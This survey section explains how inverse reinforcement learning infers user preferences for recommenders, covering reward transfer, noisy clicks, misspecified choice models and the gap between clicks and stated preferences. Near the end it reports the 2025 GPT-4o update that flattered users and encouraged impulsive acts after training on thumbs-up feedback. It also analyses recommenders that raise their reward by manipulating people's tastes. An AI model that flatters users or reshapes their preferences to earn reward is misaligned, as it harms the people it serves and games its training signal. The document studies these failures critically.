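Even without a change of environment, a saved discriminator may fail to train a new policy. Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, trained GAIL on half-cheetah, saved its discriminator every five rounds, and used each saved copy to score runs by policies of very different quality. The early discriminators identified poor runs well. The final ones, after long training to distinguish the demonstrator from a good policy, gave poor runs higher rewards than good ones. A new policy starts out poor, so these rewards would mislead it from the beginning.

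Luo and colleagues' method, DARL, averages the rewards of all the saved discriminators, about 100 in a full training run. It is also designed to remove information about the effects of actions from the discriminator's input. Two networks compress the state and the action separately, and a third is trained to predict the next state from the compressed versions. Training penalises the first two when that prediction is too easy. The discriminator receives only the compressed versions, so it is less able to assign a page's value to the button that used to open it.

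The learned rewards were tested on four simulated robots, with gravity varying from roughly half to nearly twice its normal strength. A new policy was trained on each learned reward, and after each update the learned and true rewards were compared to see whether they agreed on whether the policy had improved. DARL's reward agreed with the true one on 91 to 94 percent of updates, compared with 29 to 61 percent for state-only AIRL and 26 to 70 percent for GAIL. Some of the older rewards therefore did worse than random guessing, which would agree about 50 percent of the time. Policies trained on DARL's reward did about as well as policies trained on the true one, and learned faster.

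DARL's reward still depends on the action. AIRL's second theorem implies that such a reward can't be disentangled for every environment when the true reward is state-only. It may transfer between similar environments, however, such as those that differ only in the strength of gravity. The method also needs careful tuning. Without the penalty on prediction, the half-cheetah agent learned well under normal gravity but learned nothing under changed gravity. When the penalty was too strong, the compressed versions lost information that the discriminator needed.

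### Using the differences between demonstrators

Another way to find the lasting part of a reward is to look for what different demonstrators have in common. Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024), in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, argue that pooling all the demonstrators' records can create misleading patterns. In their simplest example, three groups cross a grid to the same corner by different routes, and one group supplies most of the records. Ordinary IRL gives high rewards to that group's route, although all three groups only wanted to reach the corner.

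Their method keeps the groups separate and adds a penalty to the discriminator's loss L:

$$\sum_e\left[L_e+\lambda\left(\frac{\partial L_e}{\partial w}\Big|_{w=1}\right)^2\right]$$

Here e is a group and w is a number that multiplies the discriminator's output. The penalty is zero only if no small change in w would lower any group's loss. Suppose being at the top of the page strongly predicts clicks on phones but not on computers. A discriminator that relied on position would fit phone users better with a larger w and computer users better with a smaller one, so the penalty would discourage it from using position.

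Ovinnikov and colleagues learned rewards for five simulated robots, changed the robots' body masses, and trained new policies on the same rewards. They also tried an ordinary gradient penalty.

| Robot | AIRL | AIRL with gradient penalty | AIRL with invariance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 581 | 1,194 | 1,880 |
| Walker | −3 | 3,388 | 4,163 |
| Hopper | 78 | 3,383 | 3,335 |
| Half-cheetah | 2,046 | 4,389 | 4,478 |
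| Humanoid | 4,452 | 1,789 | 5,108 |

Training with the invariance penalty gave the highest score on four of the five tasks. But on the walker, hopper and half-cheetah, the gradient penalty alone produced most or all of the improvement, so a simple defence against overfitting may be enough in many cases. The researchers also used SAC to learn the rewards, so their results may understate how well plain AIRL can perform.

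They chose the penalty's strength separately for each robot, using the values that gave the best results on the true reward. A shop couldn't do this, because it doesn't know its customers' true reward. Shoppers may also have less in common than robots that are all rewarded for running forwards. If one group wants cheap phones and another wants good cameras, a reward that keeps only what the groups share may be of little use to either.

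### Watching the same person in two layouts

A second layout can show how much a shopper likes button b and how much they like page Y, which more records from the first layout can't. Let u be how much more the shopper likes b than a, and v how much more they like Y than X. In the original layout, b opens Y, and the logarithm of the odds of clicking b is u + v. After the swap, b opens X, and the logarithm is u − v. Suppose the shopper clicks b on 73.1 percent of visits before the swap and 40 percent after it. The logarithms are then 1 and −0.405, so u is 0.30 and v is 0.70. Most of b's original appeal came from page Y, but some came from the button, perhaps because of its position. Given only the first layout, state-only AIRL would attribute all of that appeal to the page.

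*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) turned this idea into a method for choosing which environments to observe. For each available environment, the method estimates how much each possible change in the reward would affect the demonstrator's behaviour there. It then picks the environment that would reveal the most about the parts of the reward that earlier demonstrations left uncertain.

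The experiments used random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Each method learned from 100 demonstrations, taken either from a set of ten environments or from only one of the ten, and was then tested on 1,000 new environments. The table shows the worst loss compared with the best policy, multiplied by 100, so lower is better. In the "even" sets, all ten environments differed from one another to a similar degree, while in the "uneven" sets some were much more unusual than others.

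| Method | Even set | Uneven set |
|---|---|---|
| IRL, choosing the most informative environments | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| IRL, taking the ten in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Behavioural cloning, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| IRL, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| GAIL's reward, one environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |

Behavioural cloning beat IRL when there was only one environment to learn from. The learned reward therefore did not carry over to new situations better than a copied policy, although this is the usual reason for learning one. Without AIRL's restriction to the state alone, these rewards could depend on both the state and the action, so they could also fit the peculiarities of that environment. Learning from ten environments in turn reduced the loss by more than 80 percent on the even sets. Choosing the environments carefully added little on the even sets but helped a lot on the uneven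 ones.

Villin and colleagues also prove that the loss in a new environment has two parts. One shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations. The other comes from features of the reward that cannot be learned in any of the observed environments, so more demonstrations there cannot reduce it.

In a second test, with 100 mazes, their method did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. It often chose mazes where walls blocked every goal. A demonstrator in such a maze wanders at random, which shows that it has no preference among the places it can still reach. A shop could learn something similar from what people click when their favourite item is out of stock.

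Shops that run A/B tests already record behaviour under several layouts. The groups contain different people, but random assignment makes them similar on average. It is unknown whether the method would work on such data. Villin and colleagues tested it only in small environments with known transition probabilities, and they assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

### When the records come from the old shop

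Instead of reusing a saved reward, a shop could train a policy on its new pages to match visits recorded on the old ones. Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, calculated how much this could cost. Compared with having records from the new environment, the loss in total reward is at most

$$\frac{\gamma\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;d$$

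R_max is the largest absolute reward possible in one step. For each state and action, the absolute changes in the probabilities of all next states add up to a total, and d is the largest of these totals.

Suppose γ is 0.9, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the chance that B leads to the accessory page falls from 80 to 79 percent. The chance of the empty page rises by the same amount, so d is 0.02 and the limit on the loss is 1.8. If the chance falls to 75 percent instead, d is 0.1 and the limit is 9, out of a maximum possible total of 10. Most redesigns would do far less damage, but Viano and colleagues show that the limit is tight, meaning that the loss is that large in some environments. In the worst case, a small change in where clicks lead can make a policy that tries to reproduce old visits lose most of the possible reward.

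Matching the old visits may be impossible, because the new site may have no route to a page that the old customers often visited. Viano and colleagues suggest training a policy that does reasonably well even if an opponent can partly change the results of its actions. They also use state-only rewards, because an action that was good in the old environment may be bad in the new one.

### Redesigning a shop

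The behaviour-tendency model of Xiaocong Chen and colleagues has none of these safeguards. Its discriminator scores a state and an action, without AIRL's separate functions for the reward and the shaping. They call their approach generalised because it works on traffic, recommendation and gaze, but they trained a separate reward for each. They also claim that the model copes with changing environments, but none of their tests changed the environment between training and testing, so their evidence covers only changes that were already present during training.

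A better test would be to train the discriminator in VirtualTB, freeze it, change how the simulated shoppers respond to recommendations, and then train a new policy on the frozen reward alone. The natural comparison would be a policy trained on one point per click, because that reward doesn't need to be relearned after a redesign.

AIRL's state-only reward would be hard to use in InvRec. The recommender is the agent, and during a visit only the three numbers in the state that represent the shopper's interests can change. A recommendation could affect a state-only reward only through those numbers, so the reward wouldn't capture most of what makes a recommendation good.

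The restriction makes more sense when the user is the agent, since people usually click to get to something. Even then, the learner has to know which page each click opened. *Hybrid-AIRL* (2025) uses the state-action form because many recorded datasets omit the actual next state and come without an accurate simulator to supply it.

The GAN user model avoids the button problem because its actions are items rather than positions on the screen, so moving an item doesn't change its reward. But its simulated user never looks ahead, so its predictions can be wrong if the shop changes what an item leads to. In the earlier example, a shopper clicked B on 60 percent of visits to reach an accessory. B's own reward was −0.84, and skipping was worth zero. If the shop removed the accessory page, the shopper would click B on only 30 percent of visits, but the GAN user model would still predict 60 percent.

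People may also need time to notice a redesign. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes the common assumption that people know the real probabilities of what their actions lead to, which is called rational expectations. Just after a shop swaps two buttons, this assumption is false for most regular customers. They may keep clicking b because they expect Y, and a method that relies on the assumption would infer that they had begun to prefer X. If a researcher already knows the reward, the same calculation can recover the beliefs instead. The survey cites a study that did this for professional tennis players, using a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it.

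### New customers

Xinshi Chen and colleagues tested how quickly a recommender could adapt to new users of Ant Financial's news service. They first used model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML) to train it on the GAN user model, which they had fitted to other people's clicks. MAML looks for a starting policy that a few updates can adapt to a new case. The recommender then quickly reached a high click-through rate with 1,000 new users. Without this training, it needed about 100,000 interactions to reach a similar rate. LinUCB, a standard method that learns directly from clicks, was also slow.

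That is a large saving, and it matters because real customers would have to put up with poor recommendations in the meantime. But it isn't clear that the learned reward produced it. The prepared recommender had also practised on simulated readers and used MAML, and that preparation alone might have been enough. The researchers didn't test this by preparing another recommender in the same way with a simple click reward.

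The new users were simulated, as in the researchers' other tests of recommenders, and they came from the same service as the original users. The test therefore shows that the recommender could adapt to different people from a similar population. A news service that expanded from young city workers to retired farmers would face a harder problem, because its reward function might never have been trained on histories like the farmers'.

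### Customers who change their minds

A fixed reward function can still describe changing tastes if the state includes whatever makes them change. In the GAN user model, the state includes past clicks. In a film-rating example from Xinshi Chen and colleagues, one user moved between many of 80 categories over time. Their model's simulated choices followed these moves fairly well, while a competing model without a changing state kept predicting the same few categories. The state in VirtualTB also includes shifting interests, so InvRec and the behaviour-tendency model have to handle this kind of change too.

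This approach fails if the cause of the change isn't in the user's history. A shopper who has just had a baby may suddenly want different things, and nothing in last month's clicks would predict it. The model can adjust only after the new clicks enter the history.

Alternatively, the reward function can vary over time. Suppose a shopper clicks A, B and C with shares of 70, 20 and 10 percent in spring, and 40, 50 and 10 percent in autumn. If both seasons have the same number of visits, a single reward fitted to all of them predicts 55, 35 and 10 percent. It ranks A first all year, although B is the favourite in autumn. Fitting each season separately solves this, but leaves less data for each fit. The typical error in an observed share of 20 percent is 4 percentage points with 100 visits and 8 with 25.

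The reward can't vary without limit, either. If every visit could have its own reward function, the model could fit any sequence of clicks, and past visits wouldn't help predict the next one. We have to assume something about how tastes change, for example that they drift slowly or follow the seasons. A slow drift would suit someone gradually losing interest in a hobby, but not the new parent.

The recommender can also cause the change. Xinshi Chen and colleagues note that a recommender guides people's interests by showing some items and hiding others. Suppose a reader who has clicked mostly on crime stories gets a reward of 2 from each further crime story, while a reader of science stories gets 1 from each further science story. A recommender that maximises the total reward over many pages would gain by turning science readers into crime readers, even if they would rather have kept their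 old interests.

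## Can noisy or mistaken actions reveal what users want?

Noisy actions can reveal what users want if the errors are random, or if we know something about how people make them. We can't tell from clicks alone which ones were errors, however many we record.

### Slips that cancel and errors that repeat

Suppose a shopper intends 70 percent of their taps for item A, 20 percent for B and 10 percent for C, but 15 percent of taps on a small screen land on one of the three at random. The recorded shares are then 64.5, 22 and 13.5 percent. In ten taps, a few random ones could put C first. In 10,000 taps, the random ones are spread almost evenly over the items, so the recorded order matches the intended one. Anyone who knows the rate of random taps can also recover the intended shares by subtracting 5 percentage points from each recorded share and dividing by 0.85.

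Clickbait, habit and impulse bias clicks in a consistent direction. Suppose another shopper's 100 clicks include 50 on A, 30 on B and 20 on C, and that all 20 clicks on C were impulse clicks that the shopper regretted. The typical error in C's share is 4 percentage points with 100 clicks and 0.04 percentage points with a million. More data therefore gives a better estimate of how often the shopper makes the mistake, but doesn't show that it is a mistake.

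A discriminator rewards a policy for reproducing the mistake. A GAIL policy that matches this record picks C 20 percent of the time. Suppose training starts with a better policy, which picks A 61.9 percent of the time, B 37.1 percent and C only 1 percent. The best discriminator outputs 0.447 for A and B and 0.952 for C. With −log(1 − D) as the reward, A and B earn 0.59 each and C earns 3.04, so training pushes the policy back towards C. AIRL would learn a reward that includes the mistake, with C ranked just behind B. That suits a simulator, which should click on whatever real shoppers click on, but not a recommender meant to serve them.

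Some recommenders treat mistaken clicks as noisy labels and try to filter them out. *MTRec* attributes the limited success of these filters to the errors not being random. Skips can also mislead, since someone may have already seen the video on another platform. *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation* adds that people often click to explore or compare. For example, a shopper who opens the pages for six kettles probably wants to buy only one.

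### Weighting imperfect demonstrations

One way to use imperfect demonstrations is to give each a weight, so that better ones count for more. This needs some measure of quality other than frequency. *Beyond Static LLM Policies*, from October 2025, takes this approach in a recommender called IL-Rec, whose demonstrations come from a language model. A language model can use titles and descriptions that click-based systems ignore, but calling one for every recommendation is slow, and it tends to favour popular items. IL-Rec trains a small, fast policy to copy the language model's good recommendations and ignore the bad ones:

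1. A "world model" learns from old records to predict the rating, from 1 to 5, that a user would give an item.
2. A language model, GPT-3.5 in the main experiments, recommends items to simulated users. It writes a plan, proposes an item, estimates how satisfied the user will be, and keeps notes on sessions that went badly. The system then picks the real item closest to the proposal.
3. A discriminator learns to tell these recommendations from the small policy's.
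4. Each of the language model's recommendations gets a weight.
5. The small policy learns to copy the recommendations in proportion to their weights, and also to collect high ratings from the world model.

With D high for the demonstrator, the weight is

$$w=\left(e^{A/\beta}\right)^{\alpha}\left(\frac{D}{1-D}\right)^{c\,(1-\alpha)}$$

A is the recommendation's advantage, estimated in the world model. The constants β and c set how sharply the two factors vary, and α sets the balance between them. For example, if β = c = 1 and α = 0.5, two recommendations with D = 0.6 and advantages of 0.5 and −1 get weights of 1.57 and 0.74, so the one with the higher advantage counts about twice as much.

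The weights therefore depend on another reward estimate and are only as good as that estimate. In the Steam dataset of video games, the "rating" measures how long someone played. A game that people play compulsively and regret would get a high rating, so IL-Rec would give more weight to recommendations of it. The discriminator's factor can't correct this, because it favours whatever is most typical of the language model, including its typical mistakes.

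The IL-Rec paper defines a reward of −log(1 − D), but its printed equations train the policy and critic on the world model's ratings, so the discriminator affects the policy only through the weights. These equations make IL-Rec closer to weighted copying combined with ordinary reinforcement learning than to GAIL.

The researchers tested IL-Rec in simulated sessions and scored it by the total rating per session. They compared it with BiLLP, which uses the language model to make recommendations directly.

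| Version | Steam | Amazon books |
|---|---|---|
| BiLLP | 69.2 | 42.4 |
| IL-Rec | 78.5 | 48.2 |
| IL-Rec without weights | 67.4 | 39.3 |
| IL-Rec without the advantage factor | 63.4 | 40.3 |
| IL-Rec without the discriminator factor | 71.4 | 44.0 |
| IL-Rec with GPT-4 | 128.3 | 64.1 |

IL-Rec's total rating per session was about 13 percent higher than BiLLP's on both datasets because its sessions were longer, at 17.5 items instead of 15.4 on Steam. Its average rating per item was slightly lower. A simulated session ends when the user has received four items from the same category within a recent stretch, or after 100 items. The gain therefore came from varying the categories, and it depends on this hand-written rule about when people get bored.

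Removing the advantage factor lowered scores about twice as much as removing the discriminator factor. On Steam, weighting by the discriminator alone scored lower than using no weights. Switching the demonstrator from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 made the biggest difference, raising the Steam score by 64 percent. But a shop that wants to know what its own customers like can't replace them with better demonstrators.

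### One record, opposite tastes

Could a better method find the mistakes without an outside measure of quality? Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that it can't do so from actions alone. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into actions and includes all of the person's biases. An observer sees only the result, p(R). Here are four explanations of a shopper who keeps clicking C:

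| What the shopper likes | How the shopper chooses |
|---|---|
| C | Well |
| A and B, but not C | Falls for C's picture every time |
| Nothing in particular | By reflex |
| Anything except C | Always picks the worst item |

All four predict the same clicks. Any reward function fits any behaviour, because we can always pair it with a planner that produces that behaviour regardless of the reward. Watching the shopper use a second page layout doesn't resolve this ambiguity, though it can help separate a button's appeal from that of the page behind it. The ambiguity remains even if the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume. Without further assumptions, an observer can't rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible one.

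When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and reward together. Since running the planner on the reward reproduces the person's behaviour, this program can't be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. The explanation that the person has no preferences and acts by reflex needs only that description and a few extra lines of code, so it is close to the simplest possible. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also takes very little code, so the explanation that someone pursues a goal well is about as simple as the explanation that they want the opposite and pursue it badly.

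A realistic explanation would probably be longer, because it would have to specify details such as how much irrelevant numbers affect the price someone will pay, and why this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann present this last step as a conjecture. Their results also assume a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which the realistic explanation is the shortest. But the sign reversal is a problem even without the conjecture, because simplicity doesn't distinguish a person's tastes from their exact opposite.

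### What a modest assumption can add

People judge what others want all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions that don't come from observing behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and still hope that a few of them, with enough data, will be sufficient to infer preferences.

They suggest that evidence about how a person decides could also help. In their example, Alice calls a bet at poker with a strong hand. She may want to win money and be judging her chances by her cards. Or she may want Bob to win and think, from his confidence, that he has the better hand. She makes the same call in both cases, but her reasoning is different.

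A shop could get more evidence by asking the shopper after each click whether it was worthwhile. Suppose the answer is yes for 45 of the 50 clicks on A, 27 of the 30 on B, and 4 of the 20 on C. Counting only the worthwhile clicks gives shares of 59, 36 and 5 percent instead of 50, 30 and 20. This correction assumes that people's later answers reflect what they want better than their clicks do. No number of clicks could establish this, but most people would accept it for misleading headlines.

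### When the assumption is slightly wrong

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that very mild mistakes in the assumed model of how people choose can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. Their longer paper compares the standard models and finds that the assumption that people always choose the best action tolerates no error, while models in which people choose partly at random tolerate several kinds. But Skalse and Abate prove that none of the standard models tolerates even a slight error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities.

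Reward shaping shows why assuming the wrong discount factor is a problem. Suppose a shopper's γ is 0.90, but a researcher assumes 0.91. The researcher's reward could include shaping with a potential of 1,000 for some page and still predict the same clicks. Arriving at the page then earns an extra 910 points, and leaving it on the next step loses 1,000. With a γ of 0.91, the later loss is discounted to 910 points, so the two cancel. With the shopper's real γ, it is discounted to 900, leaving 10 extra points that could easily outweigh everything else the shopper cares about.

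This is a worst case, and a method that penalises large rewards would avoid potentials of 1,000. Skalse and Abate also prove that arbitrarily small changes in the observed behaviour can cause large errors, but their proof uses rewards that are almost zero everywhere, which they consider unlikely in practice. Their results rule out a general guarantee but don't show how large the errors usually are. They cite a 2021 experimental study in which Lawrence Chan and colleagues found that wrong models of behaviour can cause large errors and that more accurate models reduce them.

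The standard models leave out impulse because they all use a constant γ. Psychologists have found that people are often closer to hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward's value is divided by one plus a multiple of the delay. Suppose a funny clip is worth 5 and a documentary 8, the documentary is available one day after the clip, and the multiple is 1 per day. If the clip is available now, it is worth 5 and the documentary is worth 8/2 = 4, so the person picks the clip. If the clip is a week away, it is worth 5/8 = 0.63 and the documentary is worth 8/9 = 0.89, so the person plans to watch the documentary. With a constant γ, the preference could never reverse like this. Owain Evans and colleagues developed a form of IRL for such people in 2016, but the researcher still has to know that people make this particular kind of error.

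### Do users maximise their satisfaction?

*MTRec* assumes that users' actions reveal what they want, and calls this reasonable because people naturally seek good experiences. But the method also needs users to predict correctly what will satisfy them, and people who seek satisfaction can still get that wrong.

Suppose readers click an honest article and a misleading one equally often, half the time they see each. They click the next article 75 percent of the time after the honest one, but only 20 percent of the time after the misleading one, because it annoyed them. As in the accessory example, skipping ends the visit with a reward of zero, and γ is 0.9. Clicking either article then has a total value of log(0.5/0.5) = 0. The next page is worth log(3 + 1) = 1.39 after the honest article and log(0.25 + 1) = 0.22 after the misleading one. Subtracting the next page's discounted value from the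 total gives the honest article a reward of −1.25 and the misleading one a reward of −0.20.

So the article that annoyed people gets the higher reward, because the method assumes that readers knew it would spoil the rest of their visit and so must have enjoyed it more to click anyway. MTRec sets the level of its rewards differently, so its numbers wouldn't be the same, but it makes the same assumption about foresight. The assumption is more plausible for the next episode of a favourite series than for a headline from an unknown site. MTRec raised viewing time, but that doesn't test the assumption, since viewing time is only a proxy for satisfaction.

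### Users who are still learning

Some mistakes go away as people gain experience. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (May 2026) studies users who don't yet know their own tastes, such as someone who tries several film genres before finding out that they love thrillers. The user learns from the reward of each choice, while an observer sees only the choices. What the observer can infer depends on how the user learns.

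A user might be "no-regret", meaning that their regret, the total reward lost compared with making the best choice every time, grows more slowly than the number of choices. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and regret after T choices is at most √T, then after 10,000 choices the user has lost at most 100 points, or an average of 0.01 per choice. An observer who always predicts that the user's last choice is the best one does almost as well, losing at most 101 points in total.

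The observer can't be sure of anything more than that. As with the shopper who always clicked B, a record of only thrillers also fits a user who likes every genre equally.

The other kind of user chooses by the softmax formula, using estimated rewards that gradually approach the true ones. Because such a user sometimes picks lesser options, the observer can work out how the options compare by counting the choices and taking logarithms. Suppose the user starts with 100 choices spread evenly over A, B and C, then settles on shares of 70, 20 and 10 percent. After 1,000 choices, the overall shares are 66.3, 21.3 and 12.3 percent. After 10,000, they are 69.6, 20.1 and 10.2 percent, so the early exploration has little effect by then. The paper proves that the observer's average error shrinks towards zero as choices accumulate, provided the observer knows how consistently the user picks the better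 options. When choices affect what comes next, the guarantee covers the total future value of each action, not the action's own reward.

Both guarantees hold only if the user's mistakes fade over time. They apply to a newcomer to film who is still learning which films they like, but not to someone who still clicks on misleading headlines after ten years.

### What people click and what they say

Evidence from Twitter suggests that clicks and stated preferences differ, though not on everything. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American users in February 2023 and collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm selected for each person, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then rated the tweets in random order, outside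 the usual feed, and said whether they wanted to see more like them.

Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed. When asked, however, users preferred it only slightly, by 0.06 standard deviations, and for political tweets they preferred the unranked feed by 0.18. They also judged the ranked tweets to be angrier, by 0.47, and more hostile to political opponents, by 0.24. A reward learned from engagement would be roughly right about most of these users' feeds but wrong about political tweets.

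Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten tweets that each person said they most wanted. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's ranking, but mainly because it removed tweets from the other side. It showed about as much hostility towards the reader's opponents as Twitter's ranking did. Stated preferences are therefore also biased, if people should sometimes hear from their opponents. The feed was chosen from only about 20 tweets, which may have included few polite ones from the other side. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

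The study of 715 X users described earlier, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), similarly describes engagement as, at best, an indirect proxy for the values people say they hold.

Survey responses are too scarce to replace click data, but they can show which clicks reflect what users want. Milli and colleagues describe a method that counts passive engagement only to the extent that it predicts what users say they want. Another method measures whether people return to the site later. A misleading headline can get a click more easily than a return visit, but people also return out of habit.

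Surveys can also test an inferred preference. *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation* used a dataset that pairs Amazon shopping records with interviews, personality tests and surveys of the same people. A language model used only the shopping records, including the other options on the page, to infer what each shopper believed and valued. These profiles predicted the shoppers' answers and choices at least as well as profiles based on interviews. They still rely on the assumption that people act sensibly given their beliefs, but the surveys can show where it fails.

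### When the feedback is a thumbs-up

Asking users directly can also distort a reward if the question is about the wrong moment. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

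OpenAI had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes its explanation that the changes "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal". As an invented example, suppose the primary reward gives an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.7, while the thumbs reward gives them 0.2 and 0.9. If the primary reward has a weight of 1 and the thumbs reward a weight of 0.2, the honest answer scores higher, 1.04 to 0.88. If the thumbs weight rises to 0.5, the flattering answer scores higher, 1.15 to 1.10, even though the thumbs reward still has less weight than the primary reward.

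More feedback of the same kind didn't reveal the problem. Some testers felt that the model was slightly "off", but *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that OpenAI released it anyway because results from user tests were positive. If people like flattery when they receive it, a test of their immediate reaction will favour the flattering model, just as the reward did. OpenAI concluded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

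Learning from thumbs-up ratings made the same mistake as learning from impulse clicks, although it was not inverse reinforcement learning in the narrow sense. Asking users a month later whether the advice had turned out well might have produced a different reward. Different people would also have answered differently. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledges that a single default personality can't suit all 500 million people who were using ChatGPT each week.

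### When the recommender changes the tastes it infers

A recommender can also influence the behaviour from which it learns its reward. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and then concludes from their purchases that they like the products. In the earlier example, a recommender could raise its total reward by turning science readers into crime readers. If it also relearns the reward from their new clicks, those clicks will appear to show that these readers wanted crime stories.

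Being nearly certain that the new taste isn't genuine may not be enough to prevent this. Suppose a recommender can earn 60 points by serving a shopper's present tastes. It could instead get the shopper hooked on something that is easy to supply. That would be worth 100 points if the new taste is what the shopper really wants, and 59.8 points by the old tastes. Even if the recommender gives the new taste only a 1 percent chance of being genuine, its expected reward from the change is

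$$0.01\times100+0.99\times59.8=60.2$$

which is slightly more than 60. Armstrong and Mindermann show that such a gain is plausible whenever the new taste is easy to satisfy and costs little by the old standard. If people already serve their own interests badly, the recommender has even more to gain by taking over their choices.

They propose to detect this kind of influence by checking whether it leads people to act in ways that score badly under their original reward function. This requires an estimate of people's tastes from before the influence began, which an established platform may not have. Even the unranked Twitter feed in Milli and colleagues' study reflects the ranking algorithm's influence, because people tend to follow accounts that the algorithm has already shown them.
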